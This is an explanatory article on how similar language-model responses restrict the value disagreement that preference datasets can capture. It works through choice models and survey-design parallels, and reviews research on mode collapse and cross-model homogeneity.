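# How similar AI responses limit the human disagreement that preference data can record

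## How preference data are collected and who writes the options

A preference dataset contains prompts, responses that language models wrote to them, and the choices that raters (called annotators in many papers) made among those responses. Companies use this data to train chatbots to produce more of what people like, and researchers study it to learn what people want from a chatbot.

Collecting preference data resembles running an opinion poll with fixed answers. A pollster writes the answers with the range of opinion in the population in mind, but in preference collection a language model writes them, often the same model that the data will later train. Raters only choose among these responses, so if every response expresses the same outlook, a rater with a different outlook cannot show it by choosing.

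### One round of collection

A round starts with a prompt, which either the rater writes or the researchers supply in advance. One or more language models then write candidate responses to it. The candidate responses that the rater sees for one prompt, usually two to four, form the candidate set. The rater reads them and marks a favourite. In many collections, the rater then writes a follow-up message and chooses again from a new candidate set.

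Some developers ask raters to judge responses by a rubric that sets out the developer's standard, while others ask for the raters' own taste. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) did the latter when they built Community Alignment, a preference dataset from Meta described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Their instructions told raters to rely solely on their own opinion, to ignore what the company might value, and to talk to the model about something that mattered to them, such as work, religion or family.

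Preference datasets also differ in whether they link choices to individual raters. Anthropic's HH (helpful and harmless) dataset holds about 169,000 comparisons from 115 raters but does not separate the choices by rater. PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, has about 27,000 comparisons from 1,500 raters and keeps each rater's choices separate. A single choice between two responses might reflect a deep conviction or be arbitrary. Researchers can speak of systematic disagreement, meaning differences between raters that recur and reflect what they value, only when the same person leans the same way across many prompts.

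Researchers usually produce the candidate responses by temperature sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a score *z*ᵢ for every possible next token *i*. Sampling at temperature *T* picks token *i* with probability proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*). At *T* = 1, this matches the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the top-scoring tokens more strongly, and at zero the model always picks the top one, so the same prompt always yields the same text. To get several candidates, researchers repeat the procedure independently, so no response depends on what the others contain.

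PRISM added a second source of variety by drawing the candidates for a conversation's opening prompt from a pool of 21 models, all at temperature one. After that, every candidate came from the model the rater had preferred in the opening round, so the first choice narrowed all the later ones. The draws were independent in both stages.

Temperature controls randomness in word choice. Two responses can differ in nearly every sentence and still give the same advice and reflect the same values, because nothing in the procedure refers to values. The procedure therefore produces default responses, which are the answers a model gives when nobody asks it to vary its values. Zhang and colleagues generated the default responses for Community Alignment with a one-line instruction to keep responses short while still answering fully. This instruction sets the length but not the outlook, so the responses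 take whatever outlook the model's earlier training made most likely.

Survey researchers have known for decades that the answer options can strongly affect a poll's results, for instance through whether a question offers a middle position. Zhang and colleagues argue that work on preference learning has largely overlooked the same problem.

### From choices to a trained model

When a rater picks the best of four responses, the choice provides three comparisons, because the rater preferred that response to each of the others. It does not show how the rater would rank the other three. Training uses thousands of such choices, and four methods recur in this literature.

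Prompt steering adds earlier prompts and the responses the rater chose to the model's instructions, so that the model can imitate the rater's taste on a new prompt without any change to its parameters. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the parameters to make the chosen responses more probable. For each pair of responses, direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, while a penalty keeps the model close to where it started. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, has the model write several new responses to a prompt, scores them, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

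SFT and DPO can only re-weight responses that are already in the dataset. GRPO can reach responses that no rater ever saw, but it needs a way to score them. If the scorer learned from raters' choices, its scores for these new responses are based only on those choices.

### The user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss"

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a hypothetical chatbot that serves two groups of people. A user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." One group would like a reply that affirms their beliefs, such as "May the love and support of your faith bring you strength". The other prefers a secular reply, which might begin "Remember that healing takes time".

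Suppose the developer follows the standard procedure and draws four responses from the model, and all four are secular. One says that grief has no timetable, another suggests a counsellor, a third proposes calling a friend, and the last asks what the person who died was like. A religious rater and a secular rater both pick the last because it is the warmest. The dataset now holds two identical choices and no information about whether either rater would have preferred a religious response, because none was offered.

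The raters might also have disagreed, with one preferring the counsellor. That would show something about their views on counselling or their patience with long paragraphs, but not that one of them had hoped for a prayer.

If one of the four responses were spiritual instead, the religious rater would choose it and the secular rater would choose another. Their choices would then differ for a reason that a training method can use. If the same two raters kept differing in this way on similar prompts, such as a wedding toast or a quarrel with a parent, the dataset would record a systematic disagreement.

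Recruiting more raters does not fix the first version of the example. When all four condolences are secular, even a thousand honest raters from every faith and country can only choose secular ones. Worse, their choices don't show that anything is missing. An analyst who compared the religious and secular raters would find that they agreed and might conclude that they want the same thing from a chatbot. A developer who trained on the data would move the model towards the warmest secular reply for both groups.

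This can happen even when the model sometimes gives the spiritual response. Zhang and colleagues say the model has to produce both kinds of response often enough. If one response in a hundred were spiritual, a set of four independent draws would include at least one about 4 times in 100 (1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.039). The other 96 sets would provide no information about preferences between the two kinds, and choices in the few informative sets would also depend on other features, such as length and tone.

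If a collection has a comment box, the religious rater can write that all four replies missed the point, but the four training methods do not use comments in their standard forms. A user who mentions their faith in the prompt may well get a spiritual reply, since a model's default response does not show what it can write on request. Zhang and colleagues likewise hold that the models have learned about other values but do not express them unprompted. However, most people do not state their worldview in a short message to a chatbot, and most prompts in a preference dataset do not include one either.

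### Two dimensions of values as a minimum test

To find out whether real datasets have this gap, researchers need a way to identify the values a response expresses. Zhang and colleagues use a method from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, who analyzed the World Values Survey. This long-running international survey asks people, among other things, how important God is in their lives, whether abortion is justifiable and how proud they are of their nation. Inglehart and Welzel used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many answers, and found two dimensions that accounted for much of the variation between countries.

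The first dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the second from survival to self-expression values. Two of the everyday prompts that Zhang and colleagues gathered show how these differences in values could appear in ordinary advice. One is "Help me talk to my mom," and the other is a request for advice on which electronics to buy for a five-year-old niece.

| Pole | What it emphasises | What a response near this pole might advise |
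|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Religion, ties between parents and children, deference to authority, national pride, established customs | On the mother: start from the respect you owe her, and ask an older relative to help |
| Secular-rational | Reason, evidence, individual choice, openness to social change | On the mother: set out your reasons calmly, and decide for yourself how much weight her view deserves |
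| Survival | Economic and physical security; less trust in outsiders | On the niece: buy something cheap and sturdy, with a warranty and parental locks |
| Self-expression | Autonomy, diversity, tolerance, the environment, a say in decisions | On the niece: buy something she can make her own drawings or music with, and let her help choose |

The boundary between the two dimensions is not always clear. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes the first by the role of religious doctrine in a society and the second by how far people plan their lives independently of obligations to kin. But Zhang and colleagues count ties between parents and children under the first dimension, and one version of their definitions lists individual autonomy under both secular-rational and self-expression values. Later analyses, including some by Welzel, have questioned whether the data justify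 two dimensions.

Inglehart and Welzel built the dimensions to place whole societies on a map, using questions about God and abortion. Zhang and colleagues apply them to individuals choosing between replies about gifts and public speaking. To check whether the dimensions would carry over, they ran a pilot with about 200 people in each of five countries (Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States). Participants judged prepared responses and also wrote their own, which the researchers sorted by the values they reflected. The researchers also considered two other possible dimensions, attitudes to gender roles and individualism versus collectivism. The Inglehart-Welzel dimensions separated people's preferences most clearly, so the rest of their work concentrated on them. The pilot samples were small and unrepresentative, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have missed other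 important dimensions.

The two dimensions are a rough measure of human values, but they are enough for the argument Zhang and colleagues want to make. They are among the broadest known differences in values, and they correlate with familiar political divides. A preference dataset that cannot record whether someone leans traditional or secular is unlikely to record finer differences, such as those between two schools of thought within one religion. Failure to capture the two dimensions would therefore be strong evidence of a problem, but success would be weaker evidence of a solution, because a dataset could capture both and still miss most of what people disagree about. Zhang and colleagues accept this asymmetry. They use the four poles as test targets and say they do not advocate deploying models tuned solely to any one of them.

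### What pluralistic alignment needs from the data

The limit on recorded disagreement matters most for pluralistic alignment, a research programme that aims to build AI systems that serve people with different values. It treats disagreement as part of what the system should get right, while ordinary alignment training tends to combine everyone's judgments into one preferred response.

That can mean several things, and Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, separate three. Under Overton pluralism the system presents the range of views that people actually hold, so the grieving user would see both a spiritual and a secular form of comfort. Under steerable pluralism the system follows a stated perspective: told that the user is devout, it replies in a way that devout people would recognise as their own. Distributional pluralism asks for matching frequencies,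 which Wu and Bodhwani write as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where x is the question, y a possible answer and g the group of people in question. The left side is how often the model gives the answer and the right side is how often people in the group do. If 40% of a population would want the spiritual reply, about 40% of the model's replies should be spiritual. Personalization, which fits a system to one individual, is a neighbouring goal. Wu and Bodhwani keep it separate, since predicting one person's taste does not show that a system represents the disagreement in a population.

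Zhang and colleagues conclude that every pluralistic strategy depends on the ability to learn people's differing preferences. Preference datasets are the main way to learn them, but not the only one. A developer could take the 40% from a national survey, for example. But survey questions about religion do not show how people want a chatbot to talk to them about a death, and choices between actual responses are the natural source of that knowledge.

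The claim under test is that similarity among candidate responses limits how much human disagreement a preference dataset can record, and that recruiting more raters, or more diverse ones, does not raise that limit. Part of this follows from logic, as the bereavement example suggests, but the rest depends on how models behave. Alignment training may itself cause mode collapse, the concentration of a model's outputs on a few typical answers. The models that write the options would then lack variety because of how they were trained. Or models from different companies may differ widely in the values they express. Mixing their responses would then provide enough variety without special methods such as negatively-correlated (NC) sampling, which makes a response less likely to enter a candidate set that already holds a similar one.

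## What a choice between given responses can reveal

A simple model of choice makes the bereavement example precise. It shows that some preferences have no effect on the choices recorded in a preference dataset, while others affect them so weakly that detecting the effect would take thousands of choices from each rater.

### A model of one choice

Much of preference learning uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model for ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives every response a score, and the chance that a rater picks one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores. The usual version uses the same scores for all raters.

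To let raters differ, describe each response by a list of features φ, such as its length, its warmth and how religious it is. Then give each rater *u* a list of weights θ_u for how much that rater likes or dislikes each feature. A response's score for that rater is the sum of its features multiplied by the weights, or θ_u·φ, and the rater chooses response 1 over response 2 with probability

p = σ(θ_u · (φ₁ − φ₂))

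where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

The formula uses only the differences between the two responses' features. If two condolences are equally religious, the entry for religiousness in φ₁ − φ₂ is zero, so the weight a rater gives it has no effect. A rater who wants a religious reply and a rater who would hate one then have the same probability of choosing the first condolence, provided they agree about everything else. If every pair in the dataset is like this, no statistical method can use their choices to tell the two raters apart.

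The general statement takes one line of algebra. Let *v* be a direction in the space of features that is at right angles to every difference the rater saw, so that v·(φ₁ − φ₂) = 0 for every pair. Adding any multiple *c* of *v* to the rater's weights changes nothing:

(θ_u + cv) · (φ₁ − φ₂) = θ_u · (φ₁ − φ₂)

Changing *c* does not change the probability of any possible record of choices. The data fit every value of *c* equally well, so nobody can recover that part of the rater's weights from them.

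Such a direction can also mix several features. Suppose the more religious response in each pair is also longer, and the difference in length is always proportional to the difference in religious content. The choices then reveal only a combined preference for the two features, so a rater who dislikes religious content can make the same choices as one who dislikes long responses. A set of four candidate responses contains at most three independent differences, so a single prompt can reveal preferences along at most three directions. Evidence about other directions has to come from other prompts, which helps only if a rater's weights carry over from one prompt to the next.

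When the responses do differ on a feature, the size of the difference strongly affects how much a choice reveals about that feature's weight. If nothing else varies, a comparison provides p(1 − p)*d*² of statistical information about the weight, where p is the probability of choosing one of the two responses and *d* is their difference on the feature. Halving *d* cuts the *d*² term to a quarter, while p(1 − p) is largest when the choice is a toss-up and shrinks as the outcome becomes more predictable. The standard error of the estimated weight is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information across comparisons.

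### Two groups who want opposite things

In a hypothetical example, two equal-sized groups of raters place weights of +2 and −2 on how religious a response is and agree about everything else. They compare pairs of responses that differ only on this feature, by 0.1 in one dataset and by 1 in the other. Each rater makes 67 comparisons, the median that Zhang and colleagues report for Community Alignment.

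| | Similar responses (d = 0.1) | Varied responses (d = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| +2 group chooses the more religious response | 55% | 88% |
| −2 group chooses it | 45% | 12% |
| Pooled vote | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| Two raters from the same group choose differently | 50% | 21% |
| Two raters from opposite groups choose differently | 50% | 79% |
| Information from one comparison | 0.0025 | 0.105 |
| Standard error of a rater's weight after 67 comparisons | 2.5 | 0.38 |

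The pooled vote is the same in both datasets, and two randomly chosen raters disagree 50% of the time in each, but a comparison of varied responses provides about 42 times as much information as a comparison of similar ones. With similar responses, the standard error is larger than the weight being estimated. An analyst who sorted raters by which kind of response they chose more often would put about one in five in the wrong group, even knowing in advance which feature to look at. With varied responses, the analyst would misplace almost none. If the responses were varied, even 19 comparisons per rater, the median in PRISM, would give a standard error of about 0.7, far smaller than the error from 67 comparisons of similar responses.

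What similar responses limit, then, is systematic disagreement. The logistic curve is never steeper than ¼, so for any two raters *u* and *w*

|p_u − p_w| ≤ ¼ |(θ_u − θ_w) · (φ₁ − φ₂)|

The two groups' weights differ by 4, so at *d* = 0.1 their chances of choosing the religious response can differ by at most 10 percentage points. They would need weights ten times as large to split as clearly as they do at *d* = 1. Differences between raters account for about 1% of the variance in choices in the first dataset and 58% in the second, and the rest is chance.

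Similar responses limit how much disagreement about values the data can record, but they don't limit disagreement that arises by chance. When two responses are nearly equal, each rater chooses almost at random, which produces as many split votes as two equal-sized groups with fixed, opposite preferences. A dataset can therefore contain a lot of disagreement but almost no information about raters' values. For the same reason, a wide spread in dense human ratings of similar responses would not by itself refute that limit.

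*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, makes the same distinction between systematic and random variation, treating the first as structure that a model can learn and the second as noise. In the varied dataset, two choices by the same rater indicate the same preference 79% of the time, compared with barely more than half the time in the similar dataset.

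Only an analyst who knows who made each choice can see that pattern. If an analyst fits one shared weight to both groups, the best estimate is zero in either dataset, because the pooled vote is 50–50 in both. Varied responses therefore don't help reveal the groups' disagreement if the dataset includes neither raters' identities nor any other information about them.

More variety does not always help, either. In this example, the information from a comparison peaks when *d* is about 1.2 and falls as *d* increases further, because each group becomes nearly unanimous. A choice between a sermon and a response that mocks religion would show which side a rater is on, but little about how much religious content the rater would like.

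### Absent, rare and faint options

Zhang and colleagues compare the problem to offering someone an apple or a banana when they want a mamey, a tropical fruit. If mamey is never offered, the person's choices cannot show how much they value it, no matter how many times they choose between apples and bananas.

Raters have few chances to choose an option that turns up only occasionally. If one condolence in a hundred is spiritual, so that about 4% of candidate sets contain one, a rater who makes 67 choices would see one of these sets two or three times on average, and about 7% of raters would never see one. A rater would have to make about 1,700 choices to see 67 such sets.

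A value can also appear only faintly in every set, as in the dataset with *d* = 0.1. Each rater would then need about 2,800 comparisons between similar responses to match the precision of 67 between varied ones.

More raters help with rare and faint options, as long as the analyst knows which group each rater belongs to. The standard error of a group's average weight is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of raters. A thousand religious raters, each making 67 faint comparisons, would reduce it from 2.5 to about 0.08. This is precise enough to estimate what the group wants on average, though each individual's weight remains as uncertain as before. The claim that recruiting more raters cannot raise the limit is therefore strictly true only of absent options. More raters can raise it for rare and faint options, but recruiting them costs money.

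A larger sample also does not remove bias; it only makes the biased estimate more precise. If the slightly more religious response also tends to be slightly longer, and the analyst does not account for length, the estimate of the group's preference for religious responses will include part of its preference for longer ones. This bias can easily outweigh the effect of religion when the religious difference between the responses is small.

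Who pays for a rare option depends on how the developer looks for it. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study a learner that samples responses from a model and receives a reward for each response it submits. In their main setting, the reward is linear in a response's features, as in the choice model above. They measure how well the starting model covers good responses by a coverage coefficient, the largest value of

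π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

where π_ref(y | x) is how likely the starting model is to write response *y* to prompt *x*, and π* is the ideal model, which earns a high reward without straying too far from the starting one. The coefficient is roughly the number of responses someone must draw before a good one appears by chance. If the ideal model for a devout user always gave a spiritual condolence and the current model gave one in a hundred times, the coefficient would be about 100.

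If a learner asks for feedback on whatever the model happens to produce, the number of judgments it needs grows at least in line with this coefficient, up to a ceiling set by how far the model may move from its starting point. If the learner seeks out informative responses instead, the feedback it needs depends on the number of features and the accuracy required, not on coverage. But Foster and colleagues also prove that the computation required still grows with the coefficient for every algorithm in their framework, because the algorithm has to draw enough responses from the model.

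This suggests that a developer collecting preferences can use more computation to save raters' time. The developer could generate a few hundred condolences, pick one of the handful that are spiritual, and show it beside a secular one. This requires a way to recognise the spiritual ones, and it fails if the model never writes any. In this framework, the ideal model re-weights the starting model's probabilities, so a response that starts with probability zero stays at zero.

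### The same problem in opinion polls

Survey researchers have run experiments to test how the options offered affect people's answers. *The Effects of Offering a Middle Response Option with Opinion Questions* (Kalton, Roberts and Holt, 1980) reports six tests in which only a random half of the sample could choose a neutral middle answer. Offering that answer substantially raised the share of people who gave a neutral response. Because the halves were random, they should have held the same opinions, so the difference came from the questionnaire.

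The effect of leaving out a middle option rarely differed significantly in size between social groups, so the omission would mostly distort the totals and leave comparisons between groups roughly intact. Leaving out every spiritual condolence is worse for such comparisons, because it removes the choice that would separate religious from secular raters.

In experiments in the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser compared open questions, which people answer in their own words, with closed questions, which list the answers. People who saw a list mostly chose from it, even when they were free to name something else.

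Survey questions about abortion show how a poll can make people look more alike than they are. Since the 1970s, the General Social Survey, a large American survey, has asked whether a legal abortion should be possible in each of six situations, such as rape, poverty or a danger to the woman's health. For over forty years, about 40% of respondents have said yes to all six and so received the same top score. Cowan, Hout and Perrett (2021), in *Updating A Time-Series of Survey Questions*, asked whether these people really agreed or whether the scale didn't go high enough to show their differences.

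They commissioned memos from nine experts on the abortion debate, had specialists in survey design turn the memos into questions, and tested 20 of the questions in a pilot. Nine questions went into the 2018 survey. Some asked whether the respondent would help a close friend or relative who had decided to have an abortion, by giving emotional support, arranging a lift or paying for the abortion.

Paying was harder to agree to than anything on the old scale, so this question could separate people who had all received the top score. The new questions also separated people at the other end of the scale. Among respondents who opposed legal abortion in all six situations, 66% would still give emotional support and 30% would help with arrangements. Cowan and colleagues conclude that opinion on both sides varies more than the old scale showed, and they find little evidence of the polarization other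 researchers had reported.

Part of their analysis uses a logistic model in which the chance of a yes, p, depends on the gap between a person's position and how demanding the question is. As in the choice between two responses, how much an answer reveals depends on p(1 − p). When nearly everyone in a group says yes, this term is close to zero, and the question reveals almost nothing about differences within the group.

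The parallel is limited because Cowan and colleagues added whole questions instead of only revising the answers to old ones. They also expected the new topics to uncover separate dimensions of opinion, but a single dimension accounted for 87% of the variance the questions shared. Their study is good evidence that a narrow set of questions hides differences of degree, but weaker evidence that it can hide an entire dimension.

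### Training when the scores barely differ

Similar responses also slow down or weaken the training that follows. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the easiest case to calculate. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, whose first author also co-led Community Alignment, derive the gain exactly for the case where both responses in each pair come from the model to be tuned. If SFT on the preferred responses reaches its mathematical target, the tuned model's win rate against the original is

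win rate = 0.5 + 2 × Var(average preference)

Here "average preference" is the probability that a response beats another random response from the same model. The variance is calculated across the model's responses to each prompt, then averaged over prompts. If all responses are equally liked, the variance is zero and the win rate stays at 50%.

In the two-group example, suppose the original model writes more and less religious responses equally often, and a developer fine-tunes it on the +2 group's choices. The formula gives a win rate, as judged by that group, of about 57% when *d* = 1 and 50.1% when *d* = 0.1. If the developer pools both groups' choices, the win rate is exactly 50% in either case, because each kind of response wins half its comparisons.

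Zhang and Ranganath also tested several training methods on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a judge model to supply the preferences. SFT performed about as well as the formula predicted, while reinforcement learning fell well short of its theoretical potential, which they attribute to difficulties in optimization. Their analysis of direct preference optimization (DPO) shows that training on a narrow dataset can improve the loss and the ranking of the dataset's responses while making the model more likely to write bad responses that the dataset does not cover.

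In reinforcement learning, a reward model trained on raters' choices usually scores the responses. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares each score with the group's average, so if all the responses in a group score the same, their scores don't change the model.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result. Reward variance is the variance of the scores across the responses a model is likely to write to a prompt. When its average, *V*, is small, the gradient that guides training almost vanishes and cannot recover quickly. As *V* shrinks, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as V^(−1/3). If the differences between scores shrink tenfold, *V* falls by a factor of 100, and this lower bound on training time rises by a factor of about 4.6.

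One set of experiments included a reward model that ranked every pair of responses correctly but gave them similar scores. It improved the trained model more slowly than reward models that made many ranking errors but spread the scores further apart. Across the reward models compared, the correlation between reward variance (how widely the scores were spread) and the rise in the reward used for training was 0.98 after one pass through the data.

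However, one publicly available reward model produced the highest variance for every language model tested, and its scores rose the most during training, but its judgments were inaccurate and the true reward did not rise as much. The experiments measured true reward with another reward model, which stood in for human judgment. Some of the proofs use simplified models, and all of them assume exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from samples.

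Zhang and colleagues reasonably cite Razin and colleagues, along with the other two theoretical papers, to support the view that preference learning needs variation, but the results concern different obstacles. Longer training can compensate for a flat reward, which slows training even when the developer has a perfect scoring rule, but it cannot help if the choices never determined the scoring rule.

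None of the three papers models groups that want opposite things, either. Each uses a single reward or preference function for everyone. If that function averages the preferences of the two groups above, those preferences cancel out, and the function is flat even when the responses vary widely.

### Testing the assumptions and looking for ways round

The choice model assumes that each feature of a response affects a rater's preference in proportion to its amount. This is unlikely to be true of people, since someone may welcome a passing mention of prayer but resent a whole paragraph of it. The assumption also makes the problem look easier than it is, because it lets an analyst extrapolate from mildly religious replies to strongly religious ones. Without it, every response has its own score, and choices reveal only the differences in score between responses that raters saw.

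Bradley-Terry also assumes that people's preferences between A and B and between B and C determine their preference between A and C. Zhang and Ranganath point out that if people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the model implies that they prefer A to C about 78% of the time. Real preferences need not follow this pattern. In their experiments, the assumption helped predict preferences in a dataset where the responses to a prompt had an overall ranking, but not in Anthropic's HH dataset. A more flexible model may fit the choices better, but it adds no information about responses that nobody saw.

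An analyst can use outside knowledge to guess at preferences that a choice did not test. If another study found that people who choose practical advice over emotional support also tend to dislike religious replies, the analyst could guess that a person who chose practical advice would dislike religious replies. The guess depends on data in which both features varied. Demographic labels are a weak substitute for such data, since Xu and Jurgens report that group identity does not reliably predict how an individual will judge a text.

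Preferences may also be unstable. Xu and Jurgens cite a study that found raters giving inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks, none of which involved choosing between chatbot replies. Raters with stable values could still produce that rate if their choices are noisy. In the choice model, a rater with fixed weights who sees the same pair twice would switch 21% of the time at *d* = 1 and 50% of the time at *d* = 0.1. Fatigue and the order of questions can also shift answers over a session, in which case a long series of choices from one person measures preferences that change along the way.

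A "no preference" button would help separate indifference from conviction, because raters who saw nearly equal responses could press it instead of choosing at random. But if all the condolences they compared were secular, religious and secular raters would press it equally often, and researchers could not tell from the data which raters wanted a prayer.

Experience with surveys also suggests that a tie button could hide some real preferences along with arbitrary choices. According to *Middle alternatives revisited*, question designers suspect that a midpoint attracts both people with no opinion and people who lean one way but want to avoid the effort of deciding. In *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, Krosnick and colleagues (2002) drew on nine experiments and found that "no opinion" options appealed most to less educated respondents, and were also more popular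 among people answering in secret and on questions later in the interview.

Ratings are a more promising way around this limit. A rater who gives all four condolences 3 out of 10 reveals possible dissatisfaction with the whole set, which picking the least bad one would conceal. Mathematically, a rating depends on the level of a response's score, not only on the differences between responses. But some raters are strict, and an analyst cannot tell a strict rater from a disappointed one without seeing how that person scores other kinds of response. Even then, a low score shows that something is wrong but does not identify the problem. Xu and Jurgens add that ratings and pairwise choices capture related but distinct judgments, so researchers cannot substitute one for the other.

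Raters can use written comments to say what all the responses lacked. Raters explained their choices in 44% of the comparisons in Community Alignment, and Zhang and colleagues point to earlier work that uses such explanations in DPO. But explanations of a choice tend to be about the responses shown. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a rater praises the chosen response for its measured advice about how children develop. In PRISM, raters gave open feedback on whole conversations, and one complained that the model "was missing asking me questions", which choices among responses that asked none could not have revealed.

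In a conversation of several turns, raters can ask for something missing from the first set of replies. A grieving rater who gets four secular replies can pick one and then write that their faith matters to them, and the next set may well include a prayer. The follow-up message is evidence of what the first set lacked, but only raters who think to ask will provide it.

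## How alike aligned models' answers are, and why

Four answers sampled from a model are likely to include a spiritual condolence only if the model often writes one without being asked. How often it does depends on how much its answers to the same prompt vary. Most researchers have measured how similar answers are in overall meaning, which is easier to compute than the values they express but reflects those values only indirectly.

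### Similarity within one model and between models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew about 26,000 open-ended prompts from real chatbot conversations. Each prompt, such as a request for a motto or a product description, allows many good answers. They gave 100 of these prompts to more than 70 models, collected 50 answers per prompt from each model, and report results for 25 of the models in detail. They sampled at temperature 1 with a top-p setting of 0.9, which limits each step to the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability.

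The answers were compared using an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists, treated as vectors, is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have nothing in common. When one model answered the same prompt 50 times, the average similarity among its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Answers to unrelated prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

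Some of the overlap was word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both used the phrase "with bold, eye-catching" in a description of iPhone cases. Jiang and colleagues also found that the 50 most similar answers to each prompt came from about eight models on average. If every model had its own distinct way of answering, all 50 could come from a single model.

Researchers had noticed the problem earlier. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) analysed 4,374 generated stories and found that gpt-3.5-turbo's were more generic and repetitive than those of OpenAI's earlier aligned models. The term "mode collapse" comes from work on an older kind of generative model. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Fan Wu, Emily Black and Varun Chandrasekaran, 2024) described answers that vary less than the human-written material a model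 learned from, such as uniformly positive reviews of a book that divided its readers.

### A stricter baseline

Both 2024 papers compare a model's output with something that could reasonably have been more varied. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that Jiang and colleagues lack such a comparison. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic, vocabulary and format even when they express different ideas, so they will always look more alike than answers to unrelated prompts.

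Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity between answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. The same-prompt pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains under the stricter test. Its size is uncertain because neither group collected human answers to the same prompts.

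The two teams also disagree about the answers to a much-discussed prompt, "Write a metaphor about time". Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers of 25 models and saw two clusters, a larger one that compares time to a river and a smaller one that compares it to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. There were also many rarer comparisons, such as a sculptor and a pickpocket, but a lot of these came from answers that gave several metaphors. Of the 617 answers that gave only one, 85% used a river. In data from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues shared with their critics, the river appeared in 90% of answers and weaving in only 3%.

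The critics' description is more accurate, but it doesn't much improve the outlook for preference data. If someone drew candidate sets of four answers at random from the pool of 43 models, about two-thirds of the sets would contain only rivers. Time may be an unusually bad case, though, since it was among the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

Neither study measures values. A river and a weaver need not reflect different outlooks on life, and a religious and a secular condolence might score as very similar because both comfort the same person in the same tone. The choice model depends on how far two responses differ on the feature in question, which can't be determined from an overall similarity of 0.8.

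### Twenty-five raters for each pair

Jiang and colleagues also chose ten pairs of answers for each of 50 prompts and had 25 people judge every pair, which produced 12,500 judgments. Raters often disagreed about which answer was better and how strongly they preferred it. On some pairs, their judgments were spread almost evenly across all the available options.

The claim that similar responses limit recorded disagreement is about systematic disagreement. A near-even split over one pair could just as well be due to chance, so it doesn't necessarily count against the claim.

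Jiang and colleagues used Shannon entropy to measure disagreement about each pair of answers. Entropy is zero when everyone gives the same label and highest when people use all the labels equally. Because the labels include the strength of a preference, entropy also rises when two people favour the same answer, but one does so strongly and the other weakly.

Some of the disagreement is probably real. People differ in how much they like jokes, brevity or ornate language, and two answers with nearly the same meaning can still differ in all of these. A person's tastes may well stay the same across prompts. The ratings therefore show that people can disagree about similar answers, but it may still be true that their choices can't reveal a preference for a value on which the answers don't differ.

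The human data also showed that language models and reward models agreed less with the average human rating when people rated the answers as similar in quality, and when raters disagreed about them. Part of this drop is statistical, because even an accurate judge correlates weakly with human averages that barely differ. Still, a developer who replaced divided raters with a model judge would be using it where it agrees least with people.

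### Models released up to 2026

Newer models have replaced most of those in *Artificial Hivemind*, and several studies have checked whether the newer models' answers are more varied. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered Jiang and colleagues' 100 prompts and ten items from the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects such as a shoe.

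The researchers measured the distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between answers from models that different providers released around the same time. On the Alternate Uses Task, the average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest releases to below 0.40 among the latest. On the other prompts, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Both declines persisted in all 1,000 repetitions of the analysis, which varied the model representing each family.

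But each model answered each prompt only once. The distance between two models' answers depends partly on how much each model's own answers to the same prompt vary, so the decline could mean that the models have grown more alike or that each has become more repetitive. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) separates these explanations by using at least 30 answers from each model to each of 279 prompts. Across 18 models, two answers to the same prompt were 0.10 apart on average when they came from the same model and 0.18 apart when they came from different models. Random pairs of answers, mostly to different prompts, were about 0.90 apart. On this scale, using several models adds only a little variety.

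*The One-Word Census* (2026) gives less support for a steady trend. It collected one-word answers from 105 models in 96 categories, such as a language or a dance, and scored how unusual each model's answers were. Within companies' product lines, with small and large models separated, the correlation between release order and this score was only −0.12, which could easily arise by chance.

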